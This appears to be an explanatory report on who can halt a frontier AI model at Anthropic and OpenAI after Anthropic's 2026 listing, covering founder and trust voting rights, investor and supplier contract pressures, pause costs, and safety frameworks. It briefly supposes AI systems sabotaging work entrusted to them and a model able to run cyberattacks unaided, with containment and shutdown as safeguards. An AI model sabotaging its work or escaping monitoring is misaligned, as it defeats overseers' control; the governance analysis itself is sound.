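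The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings from the revised prospectus, which range from 241.4 million to 245.3 million Class A shares each. Together they hold about 1.70 billion shares, including certain stock options, worth about $141 billion at the offer price. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights as well. The founders therefore own about 13% of the company by the first count and 9% by the second. The lower figure is probably fairer, since their own total also includes options.

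Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they all do so and nothing else changes, their combined stake will fall to around 2% or 3%, but they will still control 50.1% of the general votes. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes.

The founders can also vote their Class A shares as individuals. If those shares hypothetically carried 15% of all Class A votes, the founders would have about 57.6% of the general votes whenever all seven agreed.

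### When the founders disagree or leave

Each of Founder LLC's seven members has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes. Four founders together own only about 5% to 7% of the company. The members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

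This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Musk can decide alone. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. But the seven have worked together since they founded Anthropic, and some for much longer, so they may well vote the same way on most questions.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share of the vote splits in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that this depends on enough Class A holders voting, and that some decisions within Founder LLC need more than a simple majority. Suppose the founders deadlock on an investor proposal that Anthropic publish all of its safety reviews. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the proposal, the Class F share also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. The seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, so this rule will matter mainly when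 a founder abstains or after one has left.

The Class F share has no expiry date. The founders begin to lose it if fewer than three eligible members remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, a 450-day transition then follows, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. If the share keeps its votes during the transition, one or two people could control more than half of the general votes. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the arrangement.

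If the founders lost their votes, employees would lose their Class E votes at the same time. Class A shareholders would then elect the three remaining directors and decide general matters, while the trust would keep its four seats.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Shareholders would have to wait years to replace all the directors they elect, which makes a hostile takeover harder. This could also slow down the trust. Delaware law lets shareholders remove a director from such a board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If Anthropic's charter makes no exception for the trust's directors, the trust could not dismiss one merely for being too relaxed about safety.

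### Who can take away the trust's powers

Public investors have at most 49.9% of the votes, so they cannot win a general vote, including one to abolish the trust, without the founders' help. In this respect the founders' share makes the trust safer than it was in 2023, when the main fear was that investors would combine against it.

The founders' 50.1% is probably not enough by itself either, because the trust, as the only holder of Class T stock, could normally veto a charter amendment that would harm its special rights. The founders could avoid this veto only if the charter already provided another way to change those rights.

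Before the listing, the charter seems to have had no such route. It let Anthropic convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but loops found that this required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The override Anthropic described in 2023 must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which was still not public in early October 2026.

The new structure may have such a route, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Class E would be a natural way to arrange this, because it gives employees votes on limited matters and disappears together with the founders' share. Stokel-Walker also writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. But Libnanews, which covers the final prospectus, reports only that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, without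 giving them. Mowshowitz's claim is plausible but needs checking against the charter's amendment clauses.

| Who wants to remove the trust's powers | Can they do it? |
| --- | --- |
| Public investors alone | No, not in a general vote |
| Founder LLC alone | Probably not, because the trust must normally consent |
| Founders and employees together | Yes, according to Mowshowitz |
| The trustees, with the board or other shareholders | Yes, under the 2023 design |

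If Mowshowitz is right, the override has moved from investors to Anthropic's employees. This protects well against shareholders who want faster releases, but much less well against the founders, who could ask the staff to help them remove a body meant to supervise them. Employees could plausibly side with a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped bring back Sam Altman in November 2023.

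Anthropic's employees might behave differently, because those with the most Class E votes have promised the most to charity, and some of them may care more about safety than about their own wealth. But their charities would also receive more if the share price rose. A founder could argue that keeping the trust would cost good causes billions of dollars, and that might persuade some of them.

Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust's Class T stock disappears or passes to a holder who does not care about the company's public benefit purpose. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow provisions on that purpose. This safeguard is modest because PBC law gives directors so much freedom in balancing the purpose against profit.

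### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, so Founder LLC cannot vote them off the board. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he should be familiar with products having to pass tests before they can be sold. Liddell is a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Neither is a specialist in AI safety, so they have to rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them, including reports under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

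OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's prospectus, as Frazier reads it, does not clearly reserve such decisions even for the full board. If Anthropic's committee can only make recommendations, Narasimhan and Liddell would need two more votes on a full board of seven to stop a model. These could come from Hastings, the lead independent director, and the trust's fourth director. If the fourth director's seat were empty, they would need the vote of a director whom the founders can replace.

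The founders also help choose directors. Anthropic, like SpaceX, is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors, and it has used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust can still elect its four directors, so her role matters most for the other three seats.

### Reasons for the structure, and objections to it

The Straits Times reported that Anthropic told investors the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes protect the company from a buyer who doesn't share that mission. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarises a CNBC report, says this voting structure makes unwanted mergers and takeovers more difficult.

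In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Musk's very high offer for the company because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could take such doubts into account. At Anthropic, the founders could also vote against such a sale.

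Special voting shares are fairly common among technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Such shares usually give founders control of the whole board, but Anthropic's founders cannot elect a majority of its directors. The Legal 500 describes the voting rights of Anthropic's ordinary shareholders as constrained twice, because the trust chooses most of the directors and the founders control the general vote.

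Critics doubt that the trust is equipped to limit anyone on safety. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four in office in October 2026 is mainly known for work on AI safety. One of the original trustees, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe. He is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and "not an AI safety body".

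This objection has some force, but the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and they don't have to test models themselves. Bernanke has had a long career and probably has little need for Anthropic's approval. Fontaine's background is relevant to the risk of a foreign government stealing a model. The trustees could also ask outside researchers for advice. The weakness would become a problem if Anthropic's managers gave a technical argument for an unsafe release and no trustee could tell that it was wrong.

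Other experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley convince each other that their work is good for the world. The structure does little about this problem, because a founder who sincerely believes that humanity needs Anthropic's next model has no reason to feel restrained by a duty to benefit humanity.

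### If the trust and the founders disagreed about a model

Suppose a safety review recommends halting a training run, and the founders want to continue. The trust's four directors could order a halt because they are a majority of a full board. The founders could not use their 50.1% to reverse that order, since shareholders do not manage the company. They also could not remove the four directors in a general vote. If Dario Amodei refused to obey, the four directors could replace him as chief executive.

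The founders could still resist by threatening to resign together, which might frighten the directors more than any vote. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, they could also try to persuade employees to help remove the trust's powers. A board that expected either response might accept a weaker safeguard instead of a halt.

If the founders wanted to stop and the trust's directors wanted to go on, the founders would have an easier task, because as managers they could pause the run themselves. It would stay paused unless the board overruled or replaced them. A cautious group therefore has a fairly good chance of stopping a model, whether that group is the founders or the trust's directors. A model is harder to stop when the founders want to continue and the trust's directors hear about the problem too late, or trust the founders' judgement too much to object.

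## What outside investors and suppliers can enforce

Amazon and Google were due to own 28.4% of Anthropic between them after its November listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Their shares carry no votes, so neither could vote if the founders and the trust's directors disagreed over a model. Amazon also has no board seat or board observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

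Both companies can still influence a safety decision because they have contracts with Anthropic as well as shares. Delaware law protects a public benefit corporation's directors from shareholders who complain that they put safety ahead of profit, but the corporation must still pay its debts. If it delays a model and then can't pay a supplier, the supplier can sue for the money, regardless of the public benefit stated in the corporation's charter.

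### Terms that make a delay expensive

Six kinds of pressure can raise the price of a safety delay:

| Term | How it works | How a safety delay could cost more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding in stages | The investor pays the next part only after the company meets a target | A late release misses the target, so the money comes late or never |
| Conversion to debt | Money paid for a stake becomes a loan if the company misses a condition | The company has to repay cash it had planned to spend |
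| Consent rights | The company needs the investor's approval to borrow, issue shares or restructure | A company that needs money to get through a pause has to ask someone who may want the pause to end |
| Rights to technology | A partner may use or sell the company's models | The partner may demand a model that the company is holding back |
| Purchase commitments | The company pays for computers whether or not it uses them | Idle computers cost as much as busy ones |
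| Refusal to fund the next round | The investor simply declines to invest again | A company short of cash may release a model to attract other investors |

An investor needs no contract to withhold further funding, and doing so hurts the company most when it has little cash left. The effect of other terms on a safety review depends on what triggers them. A revenue target with a deadline directly threatens the review, because each month of delay makes the company more likely to miss the target. A condition on the company's legal form can affect the review indirectly, by changing the rules it relies on.

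### What OpenAI's investors demanded in 2024 and 2025

The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 did so on the condition that the money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not drop its profit caps within two years. OpenAI could have held back every model in that period without breaching this condition.

The threat of conversion to debt became weaker as OpenAI grew. The 2024 round valued the company at $157 billion, and by April 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). An investor whose stake had grown that much would give up a large gain by converting it to debt. Conversion is most dangerous to a company in trouble, because its investors would rather have a loan than shares.

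SoftBank's condition was probably harder to ignore. SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 and could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI was relying on this money to pay for computers, and SoftBank could withhold it without suing.

The deadline also gave Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware more bargaining power, because OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion by waiting. Microsoft had to agree to the new structure, and the attorneys general could object to it. The attorneys general used the negotiations to secure promises on safety, so an investor's deadline may have helped produce some of OpenAI's current safeguards.

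Both conditions ended with the recapitalisation in October 2025, so neither can make a safety delay more expensive today. But they helped remove the profit caps, which shows that investors can get a company's structure changed without having a vote on who runs it.

### Microsoft's rights since April 2026

Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion. It also has commercial rights, which the two companies revised in April 2026. As Microsoft (2026) describes the new terms:

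- Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now get similar rights.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.
- OpenAI's products launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

The Irish Times puts the revenue share at 20%, including revenue from sales on other companies' clouds. A revenue share puts less pressure on OpenAI to rush a safety review than a fixed payment would, because if OpenAI delays a model and loses $5 billion in sales, it also owes Microsoft $1 billion less. Microsoft still has a reason to want early releases, since it earns nothing from the revenue share on sales after 2030. But if OpenAI is going to reach the cap anyway, a short delay only postpones Microsoft's money.

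The licence would matter most if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopped a release and Microsoft asked for the model anyway. Microsoft's announcement refers to "models and products" but doesn't mention models that OpenAI has trained and withheld. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down transfers of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. That makes it less likely, though still possible, that Microsoft could obtain an unreleased model.

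The April revision also removed the "AGI clause". According to The Irish Times, the clause would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI, which the companies defined as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged, but two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Willison, 2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

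In principle the clause was a strong protection, because it would have denied the largest investor access to the most powerful models. But it didn't require OpenAI to stop training or releasing them. It also gave both companies a financial reason to dispute how capable a model was, which safety reviewers have to judge honestly. Losing the clause probably made less difference to safety than its name suggests.

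Microsoft's former exclusivity shows how one investor's rights can interfere with another's investment. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft considered suing over the deal but didn't. If OpenAI had needed Amazon's money to survive a long safety delay, a lawsuit could have forced it to end the delay sooner than it wanted. The April terms removed this threat by letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

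### Amazon's ceiling and Google's targets

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Part of its investment is in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. The outstanding notes have a face value of about $6.2 billion but could become 1.84 billion shares. At the listing price of $83, those shares would be worth about $153 billion, so Amazon has no reason to ask for repayment unless Anthropic's value collapses.

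The contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus cap Amazon's stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon can waive the cap, so the cap doesn't protect Anthropic from Amazon. It may suit Amazon for accounting or antitrust reasons, and Amazon chose to keep it when Anthropic went public.

The ceiling seems inconsistent with the 14.7% that Amazon was due to own after the listing, but the two percentages may use different totals. The 14.7% is a share of existing stock only. A Bloomberg calculation relayed by Hindustan Times used a larger total that included options and other rights to new shares, and put Amazon's stake at about 9% in October. In any case, the ceiling has little bearing on who controls Anthropic while Amazon holds only non-voting stock.

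Amazon's funding conditions could matter more to a safety review, because Amazon will pay the remaining $15 billion in $5 billion stages as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. A three-month training pause wouldn't necessarily affect those milestones, since workers could keep installing computers while researchers investigated a problem. A longer pause might, if Anthropic stopped expanding its capacity.

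Google's funding depends more directly on sales. In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo reports that the exhibits let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. By October, $20 billion of this funding remained. Google's stake is capped at 14.99%, though Google can waive the cap.

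Suppose Google owes Anthropic $10 billion if Anthropic's revenue reaches a certain level by the end of June. A safety review in April finds a serious problem with a new model, and fixing it takes until August. Anthropic could miss the target and lose the $10 billion, even if the model later sells as well as it would have in May. A manager who knew this might ask the reviewers whether a partial fix would be enough.

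Outsiders can't work out how likely this is, because Anthropic blacked out the actual targets in the published contracts. If the targets are far below its expected revenue, delaying a release by a few months for a safety review would make no difference. If they are close to it, Google has given Anthropic's managers a strong reason to release on time.

### What Broadcom can charge for slow growth

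Anthropic's agreement with the chipmaker Broadcom has a more visible penalty for slow growth. It lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in convertible notes instead of cash. According to Rijo, the notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune, says missing certain revenue conditions triggers the higher rate. The notes could then also convert into shares at 85% of the market price.

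On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost an extra $400 million in the first year. If Broadcom converted the notes at the discount, it would receive shares worth about $11.8 billion. Other shareholders would bear the $1.8 billion difference, since each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. Anthropic could afford this, but the terms would still penalize a safety delay that pushed revenue below the agreed level.

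A default would be much worse. Some failures to pay or perform could make a large part of Anthropic's lease debt due immediately, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. A default could also limit Anthropic's use of the notes when it needed them to pay the rent. A short pause is unlikely to cause a default while Anthropic has plenty of cash, but managers planning a long pause would have to take the risk seriously.

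Broadcom could lose a lot of money if Anthropic stops paying. In October 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced a new company that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic doesn't meet its obligations and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, for example, it would pay $9 billion. UA.News puts its maximum liability at about $43 billion. The lenders therefore have less reason than Broadcom to worry about a safety pause.

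### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and sell Claude to their own customers. Their sales of Claude brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic warns that the three could favour their own AI models, and that moving its work to other providers would be slow and expensive. If one of them wanted Anthropic to hurry a release, it could apply pressure without breaking a contract, for example by promoting a competing model.

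It is less clear that they would want to. An investor that is also a competitor, such as Google, could have reasons to push in either direction. Google develops Gemini, so it might gain customers if Anthropic paused, but it would also lose some of the income from selling Claude, and its Anthropic shares might fall. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its reliance on a few partners could cause conflicts of interest and affect its access to computers.

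The long contracts give Anthropic some protection if it pauses training. Google and Amazon are owed minimum payments whether or not Anthropic trains a new model, so as suppliers they have little reason to object to a pause. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* also reports that neither side can cancel Anthropic's lease arrangements with Broadcom except in a default.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are more flexible and therefore less secure. They could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The first periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If Anthropic gave notice on the day it began a three-month pause, it would save almost nothing before the pause ended. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI,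 could also cancel and take the computers back, leaving Anthropic short of capacity when it wanted to resume training.

### What a three-month training pause would cost

Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic can't cancel most of these deals. If it spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

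Spread evenly, $450 billion comes to $45 billion a year over ten years or $64 billion a year over seven. In June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, about $132 billion in total. With no income and no other expenses, it could have paid these bills for at least two years.

In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in purchase and lease contracts, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the year starting October 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that Anthropic may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

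| Commitments | Average per quarter | Quarters that $132 billion would cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $450 billion over ten years | $11.3 billion | 11.7 |
| $450 billion over seven years | $16.1 billion | 8.2 |
| Due from October 2026 to September 2027 | $17.5 billion | 7.6 |
| Due from October 2027 to December 2030 | $29.1 billion | 4.5 |

The last row is based on constant reserves, although Anthropic has since raised more money through its listing. Those reserves would cover a much shorter pause in 2029 than in 2026 because the bills rise quickly.

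These amounts are an upper limit on the computing that a training pause would waste. Anthropic owes the money with or without a pause, so it would lose only the value of the work the computers would otherwise have done. Much of their work would also continue, because a company that stops training one model can still serve customers, run safety tests and do other research.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* helps narrow the range. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers. If a pause left that 66% idle, it would waste about $7 billion to $11 billion of the original range. The actual waste would be lower because research and internal use could continue.

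Anthropic could also shift computing capacity from training to serving customers. It manages its capacity as a single pool, and customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of the year, it earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing to serve paying customers. It couldn't expect the same return on a large, sudden increase in capacity, but it would need only about $1 in revenue per dollar of redirected computing to cover the cost. A training pause might raise revenue for a few months.

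Anthropic could also save some money during a pause, because it might not need to renew all of its short-term computing capacity. That capacity cost $5 billion in the third quarter and is much more expensive than capacity under its long contracts. Revenue for the quarter was about $17 billion, already more than the total computing and infrastructure costs of about $9.9 billion.

The calculation leaves out what Anthropic might lose later. If a pause delays the next model, customers may leave for OpenAI or Google, and some may not come back. Anthropic could also miss Google's revenue targets or Broadcom's conditions. These losses could exceed the cost of the wasted computing, and they depend heavily on what rivals do during the pause. A delay before release would be costlier than an equally long delay early in training, because the model would otherwise already be earning money.

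### Whether the need for capital wears down safeguards

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" for a problem in ordinary companies. Suppose most shareholders of a chemical company would accept lower profits in return for less pollution. A buyer who cares only about profit can offer them more for their shares than the shares are worth under the cleaner policy. Each small shareholder knows that refusing won't stop the sale, so most sell. The company then pollutes more than most of its original shareholders wanted.

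Critics of AI developers make a similar argument about fundraising. Each new generation of models costs more to train, so a company has to go beyond its early supporters to investors who care less about its mission. Each new group asks for a change in the terms, and agreeing seems better than losing the money and falling behind. The company can give up on safety without anyone deciding to, through a series of reasonable concessions that it has little chance of reversing.

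OpenAI's history fits this argument quite well. It dropped its profit caps after investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on the change, and it gave up the AGI clause as part of a deal that let it sell through more cloud companies. But investors didn't get everything they wanted. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors because two attorneys general and a public campaign resisted OpenAI's original plan.

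At Anthropic, the pressure may not depend on investors enforcing it. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, self-improving AI is central to the business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Managers who believe the company would lose by pausing may reject a safety review before Amazon or Google says anything.

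A company with enough money can refuse bad terms from investors. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had about $132 billion in September 2026, so an investor who threatened to skip the next round would have little power over it. OpenAI looks more exposed, since Mint reports that its losses grew in the second quarter while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

But how well reserves protect a company depends on the size of its bills. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancelable commitments for hosting and computing. Its disclosed contracts in November 2026 came to about sixteen times that amount, though this broader count includes leases. Anthropic avoided giving its investors votes, but it promised suppliers far more than it has in the bank, which could make a future board nervous about a long pause.

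The founders can also use their votes to resist shareholders who want a faster release, but voting control doesn't change the company's contractual obligations. For example, founders with 50.1% of the votes can't use them to lower the interest rate on Broadcom's notes.

The third reply is that investors should fear a disaster as much as anyone. Anthropic warns that a catastrophe could cause so much harm that the company might be unable to get insurance. A serious accident could destroy the value of its shares, so a sensible investor might be glad to wait three months for a safer model. Lenders have even more reason to be careful, because a lender earning 9% gains nothing extra if a risky release succeeds spectacularly. But they also want their payments on time and may lose patience with a long pause.

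This fear is weaker for investors as large as Amazon. Before the listing, Amazon's expected stake in Anthropic was worth around 5% of Amazon's own market value, so Amazon could lose all of it and still be one of the world's largest companies. It would also lose a major customer and might face lawsuits or new regulation, which gives it good reasons to avoid an obvious disaster. Those reasons are much weaker when the danger is unlikely or hard to prove, or would mostly harm people with no connection to Anthropic.

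## Following a safety finding to the person who decides

Investors and suppliers can make a delay expensive, but someone inside the company has to decide whether to accept it. Each developer's safety framework indicates, at least roughly, who that is. Suppose again that halfway through a training run, testers find that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help.

### OpenAI: from the advisory group to Altman

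OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it last replaced in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the framework's two danger levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. Under the framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

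If OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as High, the training run can continue and the safeguards can wait until release. If it rates the ability as Critical, safeguards are due immediately, though the run can still continue if OpenAI's leaders think the safeguards are good enough.

The finding goes first to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several parts of the company. They consider whether the safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. Their recommendation then goes to Altman or someone he designates, who can reject it.

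The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release that Altman has approved. But safety findings normally reach the committee through the company's managers and board, so it partly depends on the people whose decision it might want to reverse. Its chair testified that it twice asked for a delay, so it has heard about some problems in time.

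| Step at OpenAI | Who takes it | Moments covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing the model and writing up the results | OpenAI's staff | Release if the model is High; training and internal use too if it is Critical |
| Advising on safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The same |
| Deciding | Altman or his delegate | All three |
| Overseeing and reversing the decision | Safety and Security Committee | Release; training and internal use only on a broad reading of its powers |

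In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the new document did not replace this path for safety findings.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company had just concluded that its upcoming Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It is unclear whether a new version of the framework had taken effect by December.

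### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a rule that would apply directly to a safety finding made during training. OpenAI would need a safety case before it could continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. It breaks a main claim, such as "continuing this run will not lead to a serious cyberattack", into smaller claims that people can check, each of which needs its own evidence. The smaller claims might be that the model is too weak to attack anything important, that it cannot reach the internet from its training environment, and that staff would notice an attempt and could shut the run down within minutes.

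In the example, the testers have just disproved the claim that the model is too weak. Without that claim, OpenAI would have to show that its containment and monitoring were good enough, or stop the run.

The proposal would also change the default when nobody decides. Under the 2025 framework, a training run normally continues until someone with authority intervenes. If a safety case were compulsory, the run would stop until someone with authority accepted it. A slow review would delay training, whereas now training may finish before the review does.

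How much this would restrain managers depends on who judges the safety case. If Altman could accept a weak one on his own, he would still control the outcome, although he would have to put his reasoning in writing. A rule that also required the committee's consent would be much stronger. OpenAI is not publicly known to have made either version binding.

### Anthropic: from the risk report to the trust

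The latest known version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The cyberattack finding might not trigger anything in it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. They concern:

- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with new kinds of those weapons
- AI systems that could sabotage important work entrusted to them
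- AI systems that automate or greatly speed up research

Anthropic can also cover other dangers, and it could stop a run because of a cyber finding. But the policy doesn't commit it to any particular response.

If the testers had found that the model could do much of the work of Anthropic's researchers, the finding would belong in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weaknesses. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review by Claude of one of the risk assessments.

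The draft and the criticism then go to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

They don't have to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have approved it. They must then send their decision and the internal criticism with it. Including the criticism makes it harder for them to hide that their own experts objected. Either body could then object, but the company may already have acted by then.

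The trustees have a direct say over a model in only one case. Anthropic might admit that a model is dangerous but argue that it adds little to the danger because rivals have similar models. If this "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. But Amodei and the officer approve the report's reasoning first, so they have some influence over whether it relies on that argument enough to need the trust's consent.

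| Step at Anthropic | Who takes it | Moments covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing risks and writing the report | Anthropic's experts | Release, and internal use of the riskiest models |
| Criticising the draft | Other employees and usually outsiders | The same |
| Deciding | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer | All three |
| Hearing about the decision | The board and the trust | All three |
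| Giving explicit approval | The board and the trust | All three, but only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Reversing the decision | The board | All three |

The biggest weakness of the Risk Report is its timing. It covers models that Anthropic has already released and some that its staff use. It doesn't have to cover a model that is halfway through training and not yet in use. If Anthropic discovers that an internal model is much riskier than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its staff can use the model in the meantime.

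The officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and so can stop a step before it is taken. The August report also has a section on a review before internal use. Both checks come early enough to prevent a step, but the people who carry them out work for Anthropic.

The policy does make it harder to hide a problem. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. These measures help more when a manager breaks the policy than when a manager makes a dangerous decision that the policy allows.

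Outside reviewers can add pressure but cannot veto anything. The trust can ask for an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The decision they are reviewing may be several weeks old.

### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

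One finding to follow is whether Anthropic's models meet its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power normally make a developer's training effort nine times as effective each year. Two normal years would multiply it by 81, so the pace has doubled only if the developer achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to do this.

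In its August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, saw the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

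On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The policy links the threshold to a set of company plans, including ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development work and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. Anthropic must delay in only two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. With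 several companies close to the frontier, Anthropic would find it hard to establish either condition.

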